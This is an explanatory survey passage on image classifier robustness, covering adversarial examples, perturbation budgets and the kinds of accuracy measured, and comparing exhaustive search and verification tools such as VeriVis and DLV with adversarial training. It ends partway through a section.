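# Exhaustive Search versus Adversarial Training for Image Classifier Robustness

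## What it means for an image classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. A classifier is robust at an image if no small permitted change to that image alters its answer. A network that labels nearly every test image correctly may still misclassify an image after a change too slight for a person to notice. Exhaustive search tests for such failures by checking every permitted change to an image, either one at a time or with a verifier, a program that rules out many changes at once. Adversarial training aims to make the network more robust by training it on the most damaging changes that an attack can find.

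### Images and networks

Research on the subject relies heavily on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and changing the image means changing some of those numbers. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so they write a change of 8 brightness levels as 8/255, or about 0.031.

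A convolutional network turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Its characteristic part is the filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. In a teaching example from *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), each filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies the 75 image values under the filter by the filter's 75 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. A 5-by-5 window fits into a 32-by-32 grid at 28 × 28 positions, so each filter produces a 28-by-28 map, and six filters produce six maps. The values in a map are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.

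The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to every number in the maps, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer repeats the process with the six maps as its input. After several such layers, the network has one or more fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of these produces the ten scores. Without the ReLUs, the network would compute only a single weighted sum of pixels for each class, which would be easy to analyse but poor at telling cats from dogs.

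### Adversarial examples and the margin

The neighbourhood of an image is the set of all its permitted altered versions. An adversarial example is a misclassified image in the neighbourhood of a correctly classified one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term after finding such images for every network they studied. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first appeared in 2013), independently developed similar attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea further back, to work from 2004 on spam emails that get past a filter after a few well-chosen edits.

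Random noise seldom produces an adversarial example. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on the scale from 0 to 1) caused no errors in a small network. But an optimisation procedure found smaller changes, with an average size of 0.058, that made the same network misclassify every image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness mainly to the linear behaviour of networks, and a simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017. If each value instead moves by the same amount in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up and the score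 shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is about 55 times as much.

Whether a shift of 0.96 does any harm depends on how far ahead the true class was to begin with. The margin measures this lead: it is the true class's score minus the highest other score. If s(x′, i) is the score of class i at an image x′, and y is the true class, then

m(x′) = s(x′, y) − max over i ≠ y of s(x′, i).

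Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 5.2 for "cat", 4.1 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin, which is the cat score minus the dog score, is 1.1. If some permitted change lowers the cat score to 4.6 and raises the dog score to 4.7, the margin falls to −0.1 and the network classifies the altered image as a dog. The network is both correct and robust at the original image exactly when the smallest margin m(x′) over all images x′ in the neighbourhood is above zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) set out the verifier's task in this form in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, subtract the other way round, so a robust image has a negative worst-case margin in their notation.

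The margin also connects robustness to training. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, equals the logarithm of 1 plus a sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term is the exponential of that class's score minus the true class's score. When the true class's score is far above the others, every term is close to zero and so is the loss. When the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, no single term can reach 1, so the margin must be positive. An attack that searches for an altered image with a high loss is therefore approximately searching for one with a low margin.

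A positive margin requires the answer to be correct as well as stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust at an image if its answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, whether or not that answer is correct. A network that classifies an image of a frog as a bird under every permitted change is robust at that image by this definition, although its margin is negative throughout the neighbourhood. For correctly classified images, the two definitions agree. The difference matters once a network is in use, because the true class of a new image is unknown and a verifier can establish only that the answer is stable.

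### The size of a change

All of this requires a rule about which changes are permitted. The usual rule is a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which limits the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures of size in common use.

The L-infinity size (L∞) of a change is the largest change to any single value: adding 2 brightness levels to all 3,072 values is a change of size 2/255. The L2 size is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes: the same brightening has an L2 size of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. The L0 size is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much they differ: the same brightening has an L0 size of 1,024, since it touches every pixel. (Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes.)

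Turning one black pixel white has an L0 size of 1, the smallest possible for any change, and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Its L2 size is √3, or about 1.73. A budget of one pixel allows this change, but an L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids it. The reverse is true of the faint overall brightening. A proof of robustness under one measure therefore may not hold under another, and a claim that a network is robust means little without both the measure and the budget.

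Most of the work on CIFAR-10 discussed here uses L∞, with a budget of 2/255 or 8/255. Every value in the image can then move up or down by as much as the budget, independently of the others, so a neighbourhood contains an enormous number of images. Even very small budgets can allow misclassification. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner made a well-known network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one brightness level. They also concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. The measures are appealing mainly because they are simple to state and compute, and because people agree that the image still shows the same thing when the budget is small enough.

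### Four kinds of accuracy

A network is either robust at a given image or not. To describe the network as a whole, researchers count test-set images in four ways.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. Robust accuracy is the number one would like to have, but for most networks of practical size nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers close in on it from both sides. Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to find an adversarial example for each. It can only overstate robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed something. Verified accuracy, or certified accuracy, is the share for which a verifier has proved that the answer is correct throughout the neighbourhood.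 It can only understate robust accuracy, because the verifier may have failed to prove something true. Hence, for the same network, test images and budget:

verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

At an L∞ budget of 2/255, one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Melis and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 79.21%, an attacked accuracy of 68.39% and a verified accuracy of 65.08%. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 2,079 without any attack. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 1,082, and the verifier proved 6,508 robust. For the remaining 331, the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%, depending on how many of those 331 images are robust.

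Sources use the term "robust accuracy" for different quantities. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it for attacked accuracy, which is an upper bound. Maleki and Adibi use it for the share that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound, and call the quantity between the two "true robust accuracy". Readers therefore have to check which bound a paper means.

A classifier with high clean accuracy can lose all of it under attack. On the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an attacked accuracy of 0.0%. The top network in the table as of April 2026 has a slightly lower clean accuracy, 93.68%, but an attacked accuracy of 73.71%.

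### Testing and verification

Attacked and verified accuracy correspond to two older ideas in engineering, testing and verification, which Goodfellow and Papernot apply to classifiers in their 2017 post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running a system under a number of conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong grounds for believing that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including untried ones. If testing finds n inputs on which the system fails, the engineer can conclude that at least n inputs cause failure. Security requires assurance that at most n inputs do, which testing cannot provide as long as an attacker can send inputs that the tester did not try.

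Clean errors and successful attacks show that the network from Melis and colleagues fails on at least 3,161 of the 10,000 test images, where failing means misclassifying at least one point in the image's neighbourhood. The verifier's proofs show that it fails on at most 3,492. A better attack could raise the first figure, and a better verifier could lower the second. The choice of attack can make a large difference. Another defence on RobustBench kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% under a more persistent combination of attacks.

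In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot thought that verification was needed but that "so far we only know how to test." Verifiers have improved a good deal since then, but two limits that Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out remain. First, a verifier covers only the neighbourhoods of particular images, and nobody can list in advance all the natural images that a classifier will receive. Verified accuracy is therefore proven for the test images but is only a statistical estimate for others. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. The region in which a picture still plainly shows a cat is surely larger and less regular than a small region of fixed size around one photograph.

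Exhaustive search, when it runs to completion, is verification in this sense. However, it does not change the network, so it would find no robustness to prove in the ordinary network with 0.0% attacked accuracy. Adversarial training does change the network, often making it much more robust, but it does not prove that robustness. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to show it, while a simple linear classifier allows an exact calculation of how large a change it tolerates, which may be very small. An adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used comes close to the first case. At 2/255, its clean accuracy was 88.67% and its attacked accuracy was 72.41%, both higher than those of the network with 65.08% verified accuracy. But when they ran a verifier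 on the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, the verifier proved none of them safe.

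## Choosing the neighbourhood and counting the images in it

The most direct way to prove that a network is robust at an image is to run the network on every image in the neighbourhood and check each answer. This requires no theory of neural networks, but it is feasible only if the neighbourhood contains few enough images, which depends on the changes it permits.

### How many images there are

Brightness levels in a stored image are whole numbers, so every neighbourhood is finite. Under an L∞ budget of k levels, each value can change by at most k levels in either direction, which gives it up to 2k + 1 options. The 3,072 values vary independently, so the neighbourhood contains up to (2k + 1)^3072 images. For k = 2, a budget of 2/255, the maximum is 5^3072, or about 10^2147. For k = 8, it is 17^3072, or about 10^3780.

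The formula gives an upper limit because brightness can't go below 0 or above 255. A value that is already 0 can only rise, so it has k + 1 options. This clipping does little to make exhaustive search practical, since even for a completely black image, a budget of 8 levels leaves 9^3072 images to check, or about 10^2931.

Limiting the number of pixels that can change gives much smaller counts. A pixel has 256 × 256 × 256 = 2^24 possible colours, so there are 1,024 × (2^24 − 1) ways to recolour exactly one pixel, or about 1.7 × 10^10. There are 523,776 pairs of pixels, each with (2^24 − 1)² recolourings, so about 1.5 × 10^20 images have exactly two changed pixels. For illustration, the times below assume a computer that classifies a million images a second.

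| Images to check | Number | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel recoloured | 1.7 × 10^10 | about 5 hours |
| Two pixels recoloured | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 5 million years |
| Corners of the L∞ box only | 10^925 | 10^911 years |
| L∞ budget of 2/255 | 10^2147 | 10^2134 years |
| L∞ budget of 8/255 | 10^3780 | 10^3766 years |
| All possible 32-by-32 colour images | 10^7398 | 10^7385 years |

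Enumeration is therefore practical for one pixel. One such computer would take about five and a half years to check all 10,000 test images, or about 20 days to check a hundred. Enumeration is already infeasible for two pixels, so proofs about larger groups of pixels need a way to rule out many recolourings at once. Faster hardware barely helps with the L∞ neighbourhoods, because a computer a billion times as fast would only lower the power of ten in the running time by 9. Restricting which values may change helps far more. If only 14 chosen values could move by up to 2 levels, there would be 5^14 images, about 6 billion, and the check would take less than two hours. But 14 values are fewer than the 15 in five pixels, and each additional value multiplies the work by five.

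### Why checking the corners is not enough

An L∞ budget confines each value to an interval, and the 3,072 intervals form a box. Its 2^3072 corners are the images in which every value has moved by the full budget, up or down. That is still far too many to enumerate, but finding the worst case for a linear score doesn't require enumerating them.

In a weighted sum, changing one value by δ changes the score by δ times that value's weight, regardless of the other values. The lowest score in the box therefore comes from moving every value by the full budget in the direction that lowers the score. The resulting image is a corner of the box, which can be found directly from the signs of the weights. Its score is the original score minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or slightly higher if clipping limits some of the changes. In a linear classifier with ten classes, the true class's lead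 over each wrong class is also a weighted sum, so nine such calculations determine exactly whether the classifier is robust throughout the box.

ReLUs spoil this. Suppose that a network's margin depends on a single brightness value, and that z is the number of levels by which that value has moved, from −8 to 8:

m(z) = 1 − ½ max(0, z) + max(0, z − 4).

The margin is 1 at z = −8, z = 0 and z = 8, so the original image and both corners are classified correctly. At z = 4, only the first ReLU has an effect, and the margin is −1. The adversarial examples are at z = 3, 4 and 5, inside the interval. A real network has thousands of ReLUs, each of which can change the slope of the margin somewhere in the box, so correct classification at every corner would not prove that the images in the interior are classified correctly.

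### Why random sampling cannot replace enumeration

Testing a random sample of the images is not enough, because an attacker needs only one adversarial image and sampling can only limit their likely share of the neighbourhood. If the model classifies N randomly chosen images correctly, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the adversarial share is below about 3/N. With a billion images, that limit is three in a billion, which could still leave more than 10^3771 adversarial images in a neighbourhood of 10^3780.

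Adversarial examples can be this rare. Suppose the margin starts at 0.5 and is a weighted sum like the earlier one, where the worst change at 8/255 shifted the sum by 0.96 and a random change shifted it by about 0.017. A harmful corner then has to lower the margin by about 29 times the typical shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance of drawing a harmful corner at random is below 1 in 10^179, even though more than 10^700 corners are harmful. No feasible random sample would contain any of them, but the worst one can be found directly from the signs of the weights.

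Sampling does better in small neighbourhoods, but it still misses many vulnerable images. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for harmful one-pixel changes with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate changes into new ones and keeps the better of each old and new pair. On a modified version of the CIFAR-10 test set, this search succeeded on 63.53% of images against a network called VGG16. Random recolouring with the same number of evaluations succeeded on 15.57%, so it would have missed about three quarters of the vulnerable images. The gap was smaller against two other networks (68.71% against 49.70%, and 72.85% against 41.72%).

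On the original test images, guided search fooled the three networks on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of the correctly classified images that Su and colleagues tried. These figures are lower limits on the true rates. In their main experiments, the search took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average to produce an adversarial image, about a millionth of the full list. For images where the search found nothing, the five-hour enumeration would show whether an adversarial version exists in the list.

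### Whole brightness levels and real numbers

The counts above are for 8-bit images, but most attacks and verifiers work with the whole box, where each value can be any real number in its interval. This lets attacks follow gradients and verifiers use algebra on continuous quantities. The 8-bit images are a grid of points inside the box, so a classifier can be robust on all of them and still fail elsewhere in the box.

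A proof that every point in the box is safe also covers every image on the grid. But an adversarial point in the box may not correspond to any image that a file can store. If the margin in the ReLU example were negative only between 3.2 and 3.8 levels, a verifier would correctly report that the box is unsafe, even though every 8-bit image in it would be classified correctly. A counterexample therefore has to be rounded to whole levels and tested again.

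In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that 14 succeeded less often once their images were rounded to whole levels. For eight tools the success rate fell by more than 50%, and in the worst cases it dropped from 100% to about 10%. Ten of the 14 had no settings that avoided or even reduced the loss.

Rounding matters most when the changes are tiny, as Carlini and Wagner had noticed. It rarely affected a simple attack that moved values by 10% of the brightness range, but it did affect their own, much subtler attack. They therefore rounded the image and, if that weakened the attack, searched the nearby grid by changing one value at a time. Rounding also affects budgets written as decimals. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 brightness levels, so a value in an 8-bit image can change by at most 7 levels, although a verifier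 has to cover the remaining 0.65 as well.

### The dispute over norm balls

The discussion so far assumes that the neighbourhood has already been chosen. It is usually a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by a chosen norm. A serious objection to this choice is that nobody has shown that real attackers stay within such a limit.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed papers on defences and inferred from well over fifty of them the same rules, under which an attacker receives a random image and may add a change of limited norm. They found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a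 television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. A spammer composes an image from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Norm balls are also a poor model of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it changes pixel values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255 levels. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes such a shift, so a proof over the ball doesn't cover shifts or rotations, which have to be searched separately. A ball large enough to include the shift would also include changes that destroy the picture.

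Advocates of norm balls mostly concede these points and make a weaker claim. Since people agree on the class of every image in a small enough ball, as Goodfellow and Papernot point out, a classifier should at least get those images right. An attacker who may crop, rotate or repaint an image may also change it slightly, so a network that fails inside the small ball also fails against this stronger attacker. Robustness in the ball is therefore necessary, though far from sufficient. The 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* similarly treats norm balls as a toy game for basic research, worth studying because its rules are clear and defenders have found it extremely hard to win.

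This reply seems logically right, but it doesn't settle whether robustness is worth losing accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations if it makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. The reply also depends on the ball being small enough that the true class never changes inside it, and there is evidence that it sometimes does at a radius of 8/255.

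Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the top network in the RobustBench table, which has an attacked accuracy of 73.71%. They asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 test images that the network misclassified under AutoAttack. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their label. For 39% of these, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Without the 727 images, the network's attacked accuracy would be 79.49%.

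The study is small, and its three human raters all belonged to the research team. They also saw the unaltered images after the attacked ones, which may have raised their scores on the unaltered ones. Still, each did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, and the order alone is unlikely to explain that. If people had correctly classified the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy would have been about 90%, so 100% may be the wrong target on this benchmark.

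Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two examples at the same budget. An attack altered an image of a house so that the network classified it as a road, and an image of a sea so that the network classified it as a mountain. When Fort showed the altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, most people agreed with the network's new answers. This shows that an attack at this budget can change which class people choose, but two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often that happens.

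In such cases it is a mistake to require the network's answer to stay the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reverses the ordinary attack by altering handwritten digits, within a norm limit, so that people see a different digit but the network's answer does not change. In a later version of the study, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people judged the altered digits. Networks that better resisted ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with these people less often. One of the networks had been trained against changes of 0.3 per value, about 77 brightness levels, so the finding does not transfer directly to a budget of 2 or 8 levels. But it shows that a ball that is too large can include images that people assign to a different class. A verifier would still certify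 the original class over the entire ball, including those images.

### A theorem about all possible images

A more radical objection is that robustness in a small neighbourhood may be impossible for any classifier. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a result that appears to support this. A classifier divides the set of all possible images into classes. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images, so at most one class is too large to be interesting. For 32-by-32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each, their theorem implies that in every interesting class, and for any c > 0, the share of images that keep their class under every change to at most 2 + c√3072 values is below 2e^(−2c²). With c set to about 1.63, this means that changing at most 92 values can move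 more than 99% of the images in the class to another class.

The proof represents images as points in a network, linking any two that differ in exactly one value. In such a network, a set that fills no more than half the space grows very quickly when one adds every image within a few dozen steps of it. Suppose a class had a large interior, made up of images at least 93 steps from any other class. Adding every image within 92 steps of the interior would produce a set larger than the class. But all those images must belong to the class, since every other class is at least 93 steps from the interior, so the interior cannot be that large.

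The effect appears in a simple classifier that answers "dark" if the sum of an image's 3,072 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, is below 1,536, and "bright" otherwise. If every value is random, the sum has a standard deviation of about 16, so about 95% of all possible images lie within 32 of the threshold. Changing a few dozen well-chosen values to 0 or 1 is enough to move one of these images across it. Dai and Gifford use this classifier to show that, as images grow, no universal bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

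The theorem's strength depends heavily on how the size of a change is measured. For L2, it guarantees a successful change of size 3.7 for more than 99% of the images in an interesting class, about twice the largest L2 size that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. It gives no useful guarantee for L∞, as a trivial classifier shows. Suppose the answer depends only on whether the first brightness value is above 127. Changing that value can alter the answer for every image, but under an L∞ budget of 8 levels, only images whose first value lies between 120 and 135 are at risk. Those are 16 of the 256 levels, so the other 93.75% of all possible images are robust. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, found the same limitation in a related theorem, whose guarantee becomes empty for small L∞ changes.

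Even for L0 and L2, the theorem counts all 10^7398 possible images equally, and nearly all of them look like random static. Photographs are such a small fraction of the total that every photograph of a cat could belong to the robust 1% of its class without contradicting the theorem. The bound applies to people as well. If a person leaves static unlabelled, the images they do label form an interesting class, and a small change must be enough to turn most of those into images they would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but adds an object that anyone can see. A classifier should therefore be sensitive to some small changes.

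To say something about photographs, a theorem has to take account of how they are distributed. Shafahi and colleagues do this with a number U, the highest density of a class compared with an even spread over all images. If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of image space, a random image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

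1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form and corrects a slip in the original statement. When a class is spread evenly over the space, U is 1 and the guarantee is strong at small distances. When a class is packed into a tiny part of the space, U is so large that the expression falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

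Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed by fitting a box around the images of each class. For 32-by-32 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average box filled a fraction of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the space, or 10^−1067. U is at least the inverse of that fraction, so the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, half the greatest possible distance between two images. The measurement is rough because the boxes had to be fitted to tens of thousands of artificially varied copies of a few hundred photographs per class. But the guarantee would still be useless at ordinary values of ε even if the estimate were wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

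If images are tightly packed, the proof that adversarial examples must exist no longer applies, but this does not show that a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier also requires the classes to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for natural images. In the same study, attacks needed a smaller change per value as resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell from 4.5 millionths at 64-by-64 pixels to 0.8 millionths at 400-by-400. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 size of the change grew from about 0.24 to 0.62. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

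## Searching a finite list of changes

Enumeration is practical when a few numbers describe the whole change. A rotation combined with a shift needs only an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance.

### Grid search over rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis. It tested 31 equally spaced angles and 5 distances along each axis, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image. A computer that classifies a million images a second could check every version of every CIFAR-10 test image in about eight seconds.

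A program makes each version by rotating the image about its centre, shifting it and filling the exposed areas with black. Rotated pixels usually land between whole positions, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new brightness value as a weighted average of the four nearest original ones. The result varies continuously with the angle and the shift, so an attack can also follow the gradient, repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss. Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with 200 steps of this attack and with a "worst of 10" attack, which tries ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly.

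| Training | No attack | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| On L∞ adversarial examples | 80.21 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| On random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| On the worst of 10 | 91.34 | – | – | 69.17 |
| On the worst of 10, wider range | 91.00 | – | – | 71.15 |

200 gradient steps lowered the ordinary network's accuracy no more than a random rotation and shift, which left it at 60.93%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient attack gets stuck. Attacks that change pixel values directly tend instead to reach peaks of about equal height from different starting points. Cropped corners do not fully explain the low accuracy under the grid. When the researchers added a black border so that rotation cut nothing off, and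 trained a network on the bordered images, its grid accuracy was still only 6.55%.

Training on L∞ adversarial examples barely helped, which confirms that robustness in a norm ball does not carry over to rotations. Training on rotations did help, but using the full grid would have made training take 100 or even 1,000 times as long. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. They also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and return the most common answer. With both methods, grid accuracy reached 82%, although a random vote may give a different answer for the same image on another run.

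A finer search seems to make little difference. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports minimal improvement from drawing more than ten transformations per training image, and only minor drops in accuracy when a grid of 7,500 transformations replaced a coarser one. Grid accuracy is still only a form of attacked accuracy, because transformations between the grid points go untested. The angles that Engstrom and colleagues tried are 2° apart, so a network could classify an image correctly at 0° and 2° but not at 1°.

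### Listing every distinct rotation

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, closed these gaps for a simpler kind of rotation. Their program, VeriVis, rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest whole row and column, without interpolation. As the angle grows, a pixel moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates the angle of every crossing for every pixel and sorts the angles into one list. No rounded position changes between two neighbouring angles on the list, so all the rotations in that interval produce the same image and need only one test.

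The list is not very long. In an image with n pixels, each pixel can move to fewer than n new positions, so Pei and colleagues put the number of distinct rotations at no more than the order of n². For a CIFAR-10 image, their bound for a full turn is just under a million. The number grows with image size, and rotations of up to 2° in either direction give at most 95,496 distinct images at 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 at 299 by 299. Shifts need a number of tests proportional to n, and shears, which slant the image, need up to the order of n³. The number of tests doesn't depend on the network. VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose weights are secret.

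On a laptop with a graphics processor, checking all the rotations of one image took 714.5 seconds for VGG-19, a large network for 224-by-224 photographs. On average, 25,308 of the rotations changed the network's answer. Pei and colleagues also report verifying about 31.7% of images on average, but that figure comes from another network and from four transformations, such as mirror reflection, that need at most four tests per image. An image counts as verified if the network's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

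For brightness changes, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a gradient method. This ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of enumeration, since an attacker needs only one failure per image. However, the list of failures is useful for repairing the network. When Pei and colleagues retrained a network on failures VeriVis had found, the number of failures on ten test images fell by up to 60.2%.

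VeriVis has two main limits. First, combining transformations multiplies the number of images to check. Adding 400 possible shifts to the rotations would raise the time for one image on VGG-19 from 12 minutes to about three days, and adding 200 brightness changes as well would raise it to nearly two years. Second, VeriVis relies on rounding. With bilinear interpolation, which Engstrom and colleagues used in their experiments, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so the VeriVis list no longer contains every possible image.

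### DLV and search through hidden layers

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried to extend exhaustive search to changes in hundreds of separate values in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), starts with a region around the original image where the class should not change. It explores this region in small steps called manipulations. Each manipulation moves every value in a selected set up or down by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. A sequence of manipulations forms a ladder, which begins at the original image and ends when the next step would leave the region.

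DLV looks for a change of class at any point on a ladder. The search is complete if it tries every manipulation from every point it reaches, and if the steps together span the region. But it tests only the ends of each step, and an adversarial example may lie between them. In the earlier ReLU example, the network was correct at 0 and 8 brightness levels but wrong at 4, so a single step of 8 levels would have missed the error.

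To rule this out, Huang and colleagues require every manipulation to be minimal, meaning that it can't be split into two smaller steps whose meeting point has a different class from both ends. They prove that if this holds and no ladder contains a change of class, the network is safe throughout the region. For 8-bit images, changing one value by one level is always minimal, because no storable image lies between the original and the result. But taking only such steps means enumerating the whole neighbourhood, which Huang and colleagues call "exhaustive, albeit impractical". For larger steps, they concede that checking minimality in a deep network is intractable.

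DLV therefore begins with coarse steps and refines them layer by layer. It carries the region forward into the next layer, where the values are neuron outputs, and chooses steps there that can retrace every step from the layer before. If DLV finds no change of class with these finer steps, it would not have found one with the coarser steps either. When it finds a change in a hidden layer, it uses a constraint solver to look for an input image that produces those neuron values, and discards the finding if there is none.

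A small example shows why refinement helps. Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. DLV tested one point and its eight neighbours, one unit away in each direction, and found no change of class, even though the curve ran through that region. When DLV then varied the outputs of 2 of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer, it found a point of the other class.

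Refinement is not guaranteed to end before it reaches the smallest possible steps, though. Exact refinement also made the steps so small that the computation took unacceptably long, so Huang and colleagues required the finer steps only to come within a chosen distance of the point that the coarser step reaches.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues divide the selected values into groups, called features, and assume that the groups are independent. This replaces one search over d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ values, where the work grows as 2^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ), with m searches where it grows as 2^d₁, 2^d₂ and so on. With four groups of five values, the number of combinations drops from 2^20, about a million, to 4 × 2^5 = 128. But changes in different groups can combine. If the margin is 1 and the worst change in each of two groups lowers it by 0.6, each group looks safe on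 its own, but both changes together lower the margin to −0.2.

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a network with 1,250,858 parameters and let DLV vary up to 500 values in the first hidden layer. Finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image on a laptop. The search stops at the first change of class, so these times don't show how long it would take to prove an image safe. Even if each of the 500 values had only three settings (unchanged, up or down), there would be more than 10^238 combinations. DLV can't have tried them all, so any verdict of "safe" at this scale depends on the assumption that the groups are independent.

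### The objection to DLV's guarantee

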